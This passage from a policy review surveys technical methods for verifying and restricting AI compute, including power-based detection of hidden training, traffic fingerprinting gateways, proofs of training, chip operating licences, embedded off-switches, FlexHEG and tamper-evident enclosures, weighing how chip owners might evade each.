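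The detection method wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second windows in which no training took place. If these errors were spread evenly, a chip never used for training would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. Raising an alarm only after several flagged windows in a row would reduce that number, unless the method kept flagging the same non-training work.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented new ways to disguise training, tested them against the classifier and retrained it on the results. They mixed training with ordinary inference, slowed the chip's clock, padded the job with idle time and imitated cryptocurrency mining. To estimate how the classifier would do against a new disguise, they removed one family of disguises at a time from its training data and tested it on that family. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% over 20 families.

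The attacks that were hardest to detect came in the fifth round, when the attacker could study the classifier. One method ran a copy of the classifier alongside the hidden training and switched to other work whenever the copy estimated the probability of training to be at least 30%. Such attacks initially escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After being retrained on some of them, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of those it hadn't been trained on.

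The classifier did much better on servers with several GPUs, catching at least 99.6% of the disguised training, partly because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging, because frontier training needs thousands of chips. But the largest server tested had only eight, and none of the four multi-GPU disguises used knowledge of the classifier.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue from physics that an evader can move the energy use around but can't eliminate it, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. This is true for a fixed amount of text, but to use it as evidence, a regulator would need to know how much text the chip had processed, and power readings don't show that.

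These results assume that the readings are real. A cloud company can trust the readings from its own machines because its customers control only their own programs. But someone who owns the chips also controls the software that reads the counters, and can invent the numbers or replay a recording of innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need three protections against this: a path for the readings that the owner can't alter, signatures that prevent replay, and a check that the monitoring program is genuine.

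### Sensors the owner doesn't control

An inspector could measure a chip's electricity supply instead of relying on the chip's own reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use at the end of each step, during the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Power use drops because the chip is mostly moving data.

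Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to disguise training. The classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of them, even when it had learned only from the other disguises. The fourth was diluted LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and hides the short updates among long stretches of inference. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. An extra rule that looks for the characteristic dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule to catch diluted LoRA, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against a new disguise. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with openly training the full model.

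*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the method. Its detector learns what the declared work looks like, instead of what training looks like, and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors don't have to guess how an owner might cheat. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, whether disguised or not. In a separate day of recordings, it caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

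The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was active for only about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours of declared work. The one false alarm came while the chip was idle. Seeing no alarms in 28 minutes of activity is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip. Kimpson also didn't adapt the disguises to the detector, which a determined owner would do.

An owner could do more damage by training a model while inspectors record the declared work. Some of these recordings are used to set how unusual a signal must be to raise an alarm. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 windows used for this purpose, and the detector then missed the best-hidden training run completely. It raised no extra alarms on honest work and still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training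 job would have concluded that it worked. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure that the owner couldn't train anything during the recording.

Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. The one that had learned from examples of disguised training wrongly flagged every window in which the chip was reading prompts, a normal part of inference. The other made few such errors but missed one of the disguised runs entirely. Both studies used the same type of GPU, but the recording equipment and the model differed. A detector's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to its performance at another site.

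*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers using a single power meter for a whole facility, which would avoid the work of fitting a probe to every GPU. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. The paper's detector follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, and needs only two readings a second. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

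Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector over short periods, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, varying the work this much also meant that the developer needed 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model. The results are promising, but the power traces were simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the part that represents inference. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

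| Test | Equipment | Worst result under disguise | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine GPU models | 43% detected | The owner can't forge the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 48% detected, or 98% with the added rule | The owner can't interfere with the probe |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200 | 99.9% detected, or 0% for one run after contamination | The recordings of declared work are honest |
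| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | 27% of five-minute windows, or 87% of day-long runs | Real facilities resemble the simulation |

None of these detectors measures the size of a training run, but a regulator could get an upper limit by multiplying the number of chips, the hours flagged as training and the chips' maximum speed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, 2026) instead uses a power trace to derive an upper limit on how much computation could have been hidden. The paper reports that this limit is much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared work to find out how much electricity it should have used.

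### Recording the traffic and recomputing samples

An inspector who can rerun the work doesn't need to infer it from power readings. The difficulty is making sure that the owner hands over the real inputs and outputs, without letting the inspector read every customer's messages. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do this, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026. It works as follows:

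1. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world passes through a secure gateway. Inspectors guard the site so that no other connection exists.
2. The gateway removes places where the owner could hide a message. It overwrites arbitrary numbers in the packet headers and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries little information. The replacement numbers come from a digital coin flip to which both sides contribute, so neither can choose the result.
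3. The gateway computes a hash of each group of packets. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, but from which nobody can work backwards to the data.
4. Only the hashes go to the inspector. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, gives the owner an identical copy. The owner can therefore confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. The owner keeps the full data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes, and the owner sends the matching prompts and answers to a secure verification facility.
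6. The facility reruns the model. If the new output produces the same hash, the declared work explains that part of the traffic.

Each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other. This would avoid one of the main difficulties of a treaty that relies on the AI chips themselves.

Using deliberately unfavourable assumptions, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the inspector would store about 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the owner about 1,260 petabytes of data. The owner's disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Larger groups of packets would need fewer hashes but more recomputation for each check. Very small groups would endanger privacy, since an inspector could hash every possible token (word fragment) and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues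 recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet that the gateway hashes.

In their proposal, Cankaya and colleagues specify a gateway but don't report a finished one. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have run a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other groups have built traffic scrubbers that work at the higher speed, and stock exchanges use similar recording equipment, so the speed is probably achievable. Nobody has tested the whole system with an owner who is trying to get data past it.

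### How many samples are enough

Inspectors wouldn't have to recompute everything. If a fraction *f* of the recorded segments contains undeclared work and the inspector recomputes *n* segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of catching the work is about 95%, as with random inspections for tampering. If the work were in only 0.1% of the segments, the inspector would need to recompute nearly 3,000 segments to have the same chance of catching it.

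The formula assumes that all the work passes the recorder. If the owner has a second connection, or a cluster the inspectors don't know about, no number of samples will reveal what happens there. The formula also assumes that a recomputation always exposes a false declaration.

The rate of mismatches when the owner is honest also matters. If 1% of an honest owner's segments failed to reproduce, a sample of 300 would contain three mismatches on average. If 0.01% failed, the chance of finding even one would be about 3%.

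The assumption about the recorder is particularly hard to meet for training. A training run can go on for weeks without sending anything out, unlike a cluster that answers questions, which produces a steady stream of text. The run might use 30% of the chips and account for almost none of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues say their gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving and doesn't directly prevent the work itself. They suggest additional recorders on the connections between the chips, which would capture the training itself.

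They also argue that enough successful checks would show that the cluster had no time left for anything else. To draw that conclusion, the inspector has to know how fast the cluster could have done the declared work. If the owner can do it in 10% less time than the inspector believes possible, a tenth of the cluster's time is free. Baker and colleagues list estimating this maximum speed as an unsolved problem.

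### Proofs of training

A developer could also keep a record that lets others check how it trained a model. Ansari describes a method called proof-of-learning, by Jia and colleagues, in which the developer regularly saves the model's weights and notes which data it used between saves. To check part of the run, a verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training on the listed data and compares the result with the next set. If the record divides the run into 30,000 parts, recomputing 300 of them takes 1% of the original computation. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that would take 100 chips about a month at the speed assumed earlier.

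Yonadav Shavit extended the idea to regulation. Firmware on each chip would periodically save hashes of the weights, and inspectors would compare the logs from a random sample of chips with the developer's account. This could expose a training run that the developer had left out of its account, which proof-of-learning alone can't do. The scheme would work only if the chip's owner couldn't alter the firmware. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a claim without revealing its data, but they take too much computation at this scale. He suggested instead running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

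There is less evidence for proofs of training than for power sensors. Ansari gives no overhead or error rate for a proof covering a large training run, and notes that Shavit left the design of an efficient and provably secure protocol to future work. Baker and colleagues also want tests that can recognise code and data designed to fool a partial recomputation. Attesting which program a chip runs could in principle make much of the recomputation unnecessary, but Ansari cites an assessment by Heim and colleagues that such detailed checks aren't yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data.

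### Checking that a model produced an answer

Checks on inference are further along. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, but a verifier that knows the random seed can repeat the choices. The remaining difficulty is rounding, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, which changes the last digits and occasionally the chosen token. The verifier therefore has to accept some small mismatches, and an owner could use them to smuggle out information by choosing one acceptable token over another.

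In a 2025 experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, Rinberg and colleagues measured how much information an owner could still hide despite checks. Cankaya and colleagues report that the checks reduced this to less than 0.5% of the maximum, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. That is about 0.1 bits per token, compared with 17 without checks.

Even a tenth of a bit per token adds up across a large cluster. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Without the check, the same cluster could do it in about 20 minutes. This is the worst case, in which the owner controls every answer and the cluster is fully busy. Still, it means the check would slow the theft of a model without preventing it.

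Exact reproduction would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that inference already gives results identical to the last digit when the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together are the same. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that gives identical results even when the number of requests varies, supposedly with little loss of speed. An owner would have to log all these settings, and the verifier would need matching hardware or an accurate simulation of it. Even then, a match would confirm the declared answer but wouldn't show what the rest of the cluster was doing.

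### What can be checked today, and against whom

Cooperating parties can already check several claims. Because a cloud company controls the machines, it can tell with good accuracy whether a customer is training a model, even if the customer makes some effort to hide it. A developer that wants to show which model produced an answer can hand over its settings and let someone else rerun the request. It can also keep training logs for an auditor to sample, although the auditor would have to trust that the logs are complete.

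If a cluster's owner is hostile, nobody can yet confirm how many operations a training run used, or that the cluster did no undeclared training. Baker and colleagues expect that owners will be able to get around both the on-chip features and the external devices until there is substantial further research. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance sooner, because neither needs new technology.

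External power sensors seem the closest to changing this, since they work on existing chips and don't rely on what the owner reports. The experiments with real hardware used one H200, and the researchers acted as the attackers. A more convincing test would put the sensors on a full rack, have inspectors record the declared work, and give an independent team the detector and several months to hide a training run from it.

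## Limiting what a chip can do

An owner who keeps smuggled chips offline, in a country that inspectors can't enter, can ignore location checks and workload detectors. A restriction built into the chip would still affect that owner, because it would slow or stop the chip without anyone visiting.

### How an operating licence works

Operating licences are the signed permits used in offline licensing. Petrie (2024) worked out how to use them on existing chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. Each licence would be a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator would sign the file with a private key. The chip would then go through these steps:

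1. It starts up and checks the signature on its firmware, so the owner can't load a version without the licensing function.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the file names this chip, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a plausible number and the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
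4. It subtracts from the meter as it works.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under a week. Switching the chip off forfeits any unused cycles.

None of this needs an internet connection, which is why the method is called offline licensing. The owner could email a list of chip identities to the regulator and load the files it sends back. Petrie thought engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, because the H100 appears to have the necessary security features already. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that need research.

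One difficulty is that a chip has to record which licences it has used, in a form the owner can't erase. It could do this with tiny fuses that burn only once, but Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and each licence burned one, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. Weekly licences would need 260 fuses. The chip could instead produce a random number each time it starts and accept only a licence for that number, so an old licence would never work again. But it would then need a new licence from the regulator after every restart.

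A mistake by the manufacturer could also undo the scheme. Any signed firmware with a high enough version number will run, so one faulty release could remove the licensing limits from every chip that installed it and never installed the fix. Chips already sold would also need the licensing firmware. Petrie suggests making warranties or future purchases depend on installing it. That might persuade a cloud company, but it gives someone in China with smuggled chips no reason to cooperate.

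The easiest way around the licence may need no technical skill. A licence specifies which chip may run but not where, so a shell company in Malaysia could apply for licences, receive the files and forward them to Shenzhen, where the chips really are. Petrie responds that a regulator who finds chips missing in a random inspection can stop issuing licences for them. Offline licensing therefore depends on inspections or location checks to identify whom to refuse. It also helps enforce those checks, because a chip that failed them would stop working within weeks, even if nobody could find it.

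### Limits on connecting chips

A cap on how fast chips exchange data would hinder frontier training without making the owner ask permission every week. One version, which Ansari traces to a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would limit each chip's communication outside a pre-authorised group, or pod, to less than 1 gigabyte a second. By comparison, an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips over Nvidia's NVLink connection. A related proposal, Fixed Set, would have each chip accept fast connections only from specific chips approved in advance.

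Suppose two pods are training a model with 100 billion weights and have to exchange two bytes for each weight, or 200 gigabytes, after every step. At 900 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes about a fifth of a second. At 1 gigabyte a second, it takes more than three minutes, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. But if the developer finds a way to exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the delay averages 0.4 seconds a step. A pod with many chips could also shorten the transfer by splitting it among the chips' separate connections.

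Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are much smaller than frontier models, and frequent data exchanges still make training easier. But nobody has published an analysis of which cap would prevent frontier training without affecting ordinary scientific computing, so a regulator would have to guess where to set it. The regulator might also have to keep lowering the cap on chips that customers had already bought.

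A cap could use encryption instead of limiting speed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that encrypt everything they send and share the key only with approved partners, so no other chip can read the data. They estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting all NVLink traffic would therefore use about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting the slower link to the wider network about 0.5%. Based on these rough calculations, the overhead seems tolerable. Nvidia already encrypts traffic between GPUs on Blackwell for commercial reasons, but that encryption doesn't let a regulator decide which chips may be partners.

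### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

A licence enforced by firmware has a single checkpoint, and an attacker who gets past it can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of checkpoints instead. Small circuits called security blocks would be spread across the chip, each doing a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right.

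Each block has its own allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it out. The authoriser returns a licence valid only for that number, and the block checks the licence's signature and tops up its allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its job and the chip's results become useless. Petrie chose this dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving, because nobody can reliably send an "off" message to a chip in an unknown, shielded room.

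Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. The smallest published one takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks the share is

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

The calculation shows that the blocks wouldn't take up much of the chip, but not that designers could fit 10,000 of them into a working processor without slowing it down, or that the blocks would resist removal. Petrie concedes that they could complicate the physical layout and that a flaw in them could stop lawful use. The proposal reports no test chip and no trial on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that engineers use to try out circuits. Petrie also analyzes the listed attacks and countermeasures only on paper.

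The security argument for Petrie's design depends on the number of blocks. An attacker usually has to succeed only once, but here has to disable every block without damaging the chip. If each attempt worked 99.9% of the time, the chance of succeeding 10,000 times in a row would be 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or less than one in 20,000.

Putting 10,000 security blocks on a chip multiplies an attacker's work only if each block has to be defeated separately, and copies of one circuit all have the same flaws. An attacker who found, say, a voltage pattern that made the signature check pass might be able to use it on all of them at once. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs, with different algorithms and randomised timing. One design uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and a licence has to reproduce 50 of them chosen at random. Mixing designs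 would help against a flaw in one algorithm, but it would also give auditors more circuits to check. It would not stop someone who persuaded or forced the authoriser to issue licences.

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Stopping a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal, and Petrie claims less for the blocks there. Such a state may have helped to design or make the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the algorithms.

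The random numbers could create a problem for the owner. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of them for each renewal, but I get 160 kilobytes for 10,000 blocks at 16 bytes each. At that size, a data centre with 100,000 chips that renewed daily would send out 16 gigabytes a day.

A dishonest chipmaker could hide data in random-looking numbers and, in theory, extract a one-terabyte model in about two months. An owner who had disconnected its data centre to prevent such theft would probably object to this risk.

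### FlexHEG, a regime built around the chip

An operating licence controls only whether a chip runs. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would allow some kinds of work and block others, under rules that states could change later. David "davidad" Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) developed the original concept, and ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), is the fullest account of how FlexHEG's components would fit together as a regime.

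The guard processor, which its designers call a guarantee processor, sits with the AI chip and its memory inside a sealed enclosure. In the strongest version, every instruction and piece of data has to pass through an interlock, which lets the guarantee processor read and block that traffic, so nobody has to trust the AI chip itself, which could come from a rival's company. The interlock has to keep up with the chip's traffic, though, so designers might have to upgrade it for each new generation of chips.

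A training run under an enforced rule could go like this:

1. The developer lists the chips that will work together. Their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, after asking an outside authority for approval if the rules require it.
2. As the run proceeds, the developer's software declares each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or sending a result to another chip.
3. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results to check that the declarations are true. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep up with one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip.
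4. The guarantee processors combine their records and compare them with the rule set. A rule might say that any model trained with more than a certain number of operations must include a particular safety feature.
5. If the run breaks a rule, the guarantee processor stops the chip from continuing. If it keeps to the rules, the processor can sign a certificate that says so without revealing the model.

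The rule set is firmware, so states could revise it without replacing any hardware. A guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough authorised parties had signed it, for example five of seven. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole rule set.

Owners might refuse an update that restricted them further, so each chip would need a new licence from time to time. The licence would specify the oldest firmware version the chip may still run. Petrie and colleagues give the example of requiring an update every three months. A shorter period would put new rules into effect sooner but give owners more work.

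States could use the same hardware only to produce certificates, without enforcement, and respond to violations through ordinary diplomacy. A tamper-evident enclosure would then be enough. If the chip has to enforce promises about the future, the owner must not be able to remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip, so the enclosure would have to destroy the chip when someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would send a surge of voltage through the chip, fuses spread across it, and a thin layer of material that burns it.

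Even a perfect device would leave gaps. It monitors computation, not what people do with the results, so it couldn't distinguish a search for software flaws intended to repair them from one intended to exploit them. A country that can make its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without a guarantee processor.

Petrie and colleagues argue that the main powers might stay in an agreement anyway. In their model, an agreement is stable if a state that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the balance of power. At those limits, breaking the agreement is worth roughly the same as keeping it. If keeping it is worth 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing, then breaking it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or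 about 1.01. A government that valued winning at three times the status quo would break the agreement on the same odds. The result depends on how governments see the race and on how quickly others would notice a violation, because fast detection lowers the violator's chance of winning.

### How much of FlexHEG engineers could build

Petrie and Aarne think software could provide a weak version of such limits fairly soon. Confidential computing can already sign a record of the programs and data loaded for training, and at least two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on such records in 2025. These records help verify what a developer did with its chips, but they can't stop the developer from running other software without records.

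For a version with its own hardware, they favour the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster. It already handles and encrypts the traffic that a guarantee processor would need to see, and data centres can replace it without changing the AI chip. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier between customers. An independent project with $10 million to $100 million could, in their estimate, develop a working system from four parts:

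| Part | What remains to do | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt seals, locks and cameras to hot machines that need repairs | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | Review existing network cards, then design an open processor that rivals can audit | 12–44 person-years |
| Record of operations | Create a language for describing the work, and ways to check each step | About 24 person-years |
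| Automatic rule checks | Turn the records into a verdict on the whole training run | At least 14 person-years |

Developing the parts would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years, a modest amount for a chip company, not counting the work of combining them and hiring people to attack the result. The enclosure and the processor need mostly familiar engineering, although the enclosure in this plan reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. The last two parts need more research. A million chips could produce 10 gigabytes of records a second, too much for any one device to store, so the processors would have to summarise the records without losing what the rule depends on.

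Petrie and Aarne expected the parts to be deployed within two to four years if they were easy to integrate with existing servers. Building the functions into the AI chip itself would be more secure but slower. They estimated that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years until developers no longer wanted the older chips for frontier work. If chipmakers started in January 2027, restricted chips would come to dominate frontier training between late 2030 and late 2034.

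The prototypes are far from the full design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) described work on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf parts, cost less than $5,000 a unit and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype could take detailed measurements of power use. Such a device can help to recognise a workload, but it doesn't show that the hardware can control the chip's data, agree on a rule across many chips or survive an attack on the enclosure, which are harder. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among the proposed solutions.

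### Locks on other products

Companies have sold hardware with built-in restrictions for years. None of these restrictions had to withstand a government's attempts to break them, but they show how such restrictions fail and what they can achieve before failing.

With Intel On Demand, server customers could pay to switch on functions already present in their processors. Ansari notes that this resembles a RAND proposal in which a GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Intel's product shows that a chipmaker can sell a processor and still control some of its functions afterwards with signed files. It provides little evidence about security, because a data-centre company had much less reason to break the lock than a state would. The company would have saved a fee but risked its warranty and its relations with a supplier, while a state that unlocked 10,000 AI chips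 would gain a training cluster it couldn't buy.

In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their speed when it detected Ethereum mining, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. Within weeks of launching the first card, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit on that card. Independent programmers then recovered most of the lost speed on later cards, and by mid-2022 mining software could run them at full speed. Hackers who broke into Nvidia that year also demanded that it remove the limiter.

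Petrie argues that an operating licence would be simpler than the limiter because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. This is a fair point, and it counts against FlexHEG's more ambitious rules, which must do so. But the manufacturer also accidentally released a working driver without the restriction. That mistake had nothing to do with recognising mining, and the same kind of mistake could undo a firmware licence. The people who defeated the limiter were hobbyists and small companies hoping to earn a few dollars a day per card, whereas a state would have far more to spend and to gain.

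Phone activation locks are the most encouraging case. In September 2013, Apple introduced a lock that required the owner's password before anyone else could set up a stolen iPhone. Officials reported in 2015 that iPhone thefts had fallen by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco in the year after the lock was introduced, and that smartphone thefts in London had fallen by half. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in policing or crime may explain part of the fall. Phone theft in London has since risen, and many stolen phones end up in China, where dealers sell them for parts or find ways to use them.

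The lock made a stolen phone less valuable without making it worthless. An operating licence could do the same to a smuggled chip, because a buyer would pay less for hardware that might stop working next month. Thieves also tricked owners into giving up their passwords, which is easier than breaking the phone's security. Smugglers could do something similar by getting licences under a false name. The comparison is weakest for a state, which wouldn't need to resell the chips and could spread the cost of one successful attack over its whole stock.

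### Who controls the switch

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. He argued that such a permanent flaw would eventually be open to hackers and hostile states. He rejected the comparison with phone locks because phone owners choose to use those locks and control them. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier over alleged security risks in the H20, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to be emphatic.

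Supporters of licensing reply that they aren't proposing a remote control. Petrie and colleagues say that a FlexHEG device never "phones home" without the owner's permission. Owners could compile the updates themselves from public code and use the chips without any network connection, so an intruder would have no channel for sending a stop command.

That answers part of Reber's objection. A hacker who takes over a regulator's website can't instantly switch off a hospital's servers if the servers already have their licences. But whoever issues the licences can still stop every chip by not renewing them. If licences last a week, this takes at most a week longer than using a remote off-switch. The signing key would also be an attractive target. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips that depended on it.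 Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Longer licences give lawful users more time to recover from such an attack or a clerical error, but they also give violators more time, so no licence length avoids both problems. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 10,000 chips takes about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With a three-month licence, someone who seized the cluster could complete three such runs before the cluster stopped. An owner who expected to lose permission could also stockpile licences, unless the regulator required proof that earlier ones had been used.

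Many governments would worry more about error and abuse than about hackers. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because it would give whoever controlled it enormous leverage over them. Requiring several states to sign each licence would stop any one of them from imposing a rule alone, but a few could still block a renewal. If five of seven states must sign, any three can shut down everyone's chips by refusing.

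To address this, FlexHEG's designers propose a minimal set of rules that owners could always fall back on. It might limit only the size of clusters, so a hospital or a small company could keep using its chips whatever the states decided. But Petrie and Aarne admit that if someone found a security flaw in this fallback, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation. The limit is also hard to choose, because a higher one would protect owners more but leave the states with less control.

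Buyers may avoid restricted chips by going to another supplier. The best reply, from Petrie's 2024 proposal, is that licensing could let Nvidia sell to customers who otherwise couldn't buy its chips. A Chinese company that could get Nvidia chips only under licence might well accept. But the Chinese government, which has already limited imports of chips without such restrictions, might refuse, and Huawei's next chip would make refusal easier. Customers in countries with free access to Nvidia's chips have even less reason to accept a licence, unless every serious competitor has to include one. Buyers are therefore most likely to accept built-in restrictions as a condition for relaxing an export ban, but those buyers also have the strongest motive to remove them.

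## Protecting the mechanism from the chip's owner

An owner can take chips to a laboratory, ruin a few dozen while learning how they work, and use the resulting method on the rest. If that method yields the device keys or lets the owner change the firmware, identity checks, location checks and operating licences stop working on those chips. Engineers have spent decades protecting small security devices from the people who hold them, with mixed results. They have much less experience protecting AI chips this way, so the evidence for chip governance is weakest here.

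### What an owner could attack

The device key is the obvious target, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting it the main security problem for location checks. A licensing scheme also depends on a small memory that the owner can't rewrite, which O'Gara and colleagues say would hold the chip's identity and the licence issuer's public key. An owner who could replace that key could issue its own licences, and resetting the usage counter would remove the need for licences altogether.

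Signature checks make it hard to replace the firmware. But the first check has to run from code that the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip, so an update can't fix a flaw in that code.

The connections between parts need protection too. An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package: the processor, its memory, and a layer called the interposer that joins them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might take these pieces apart and reassemble them without breaking into any of them. To prevent this, the parts could check one another's identities and stop working if they are in a new combination. The secure part of the chip also needs accurate data, because if an owner can feed it false counter readings, it will sign them like any others.

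An owner could look for flaws in the software, take measurements from outside while the chip runs, disturb the chip at a critical moment, or open it and change its circuits. Software flaws are the easiest to exploit on a large scale because thousands of people can use a flaw that one person finds. Changing circuits takes skilled work on every chip. Outside measurements are a particular problem for inspectors because they may leave no trace.

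Protection against such measurements takes up space on the chip. Based on experience with smart cards and payment terminals, Ansari thinks the embedded off-switch design's budget of 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add this protection.

The attackers' equipment is also getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues mention electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them. Chipmakers need the same tools to find out why chips fail, so governments can't easily keep them off the market. Smaller circuits and more layers make it harder for an attacker to find a particular target, but also harder for a defender to find a back door hidden in the design.

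### How protective enclosures work

One common design wraps the device in a fine mesh of wires and keeps measuring the mesh's electrical properties. If someone cuts or drills through it, the measurements change, and a circuit inside erases the device's cryptographic keys before the intruder can reach them, a response called zeroization. IBM's 4765, an expansion card that holds keys for servers, works this way. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an AI chip could similarly erase a key it needs to start up.

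IBM's 4765 earned level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about how its protection works. This secrecy may slow attackers, but a foreign government would therefore have to take the protection largely on trust.

A mesh that relies on constant measurement needs power even when the device is switched off or in a lorry, so it needs a battery. *B-TREPID* (2018), a paper from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, describes an envelope that avoids this. No two envelopes come out of manufacturing exactly alike, and the small differences affect how the mesh stores electric charge, a property called capacitance. The system uses them as follows:

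1. When the device powers on, a circuit checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits.
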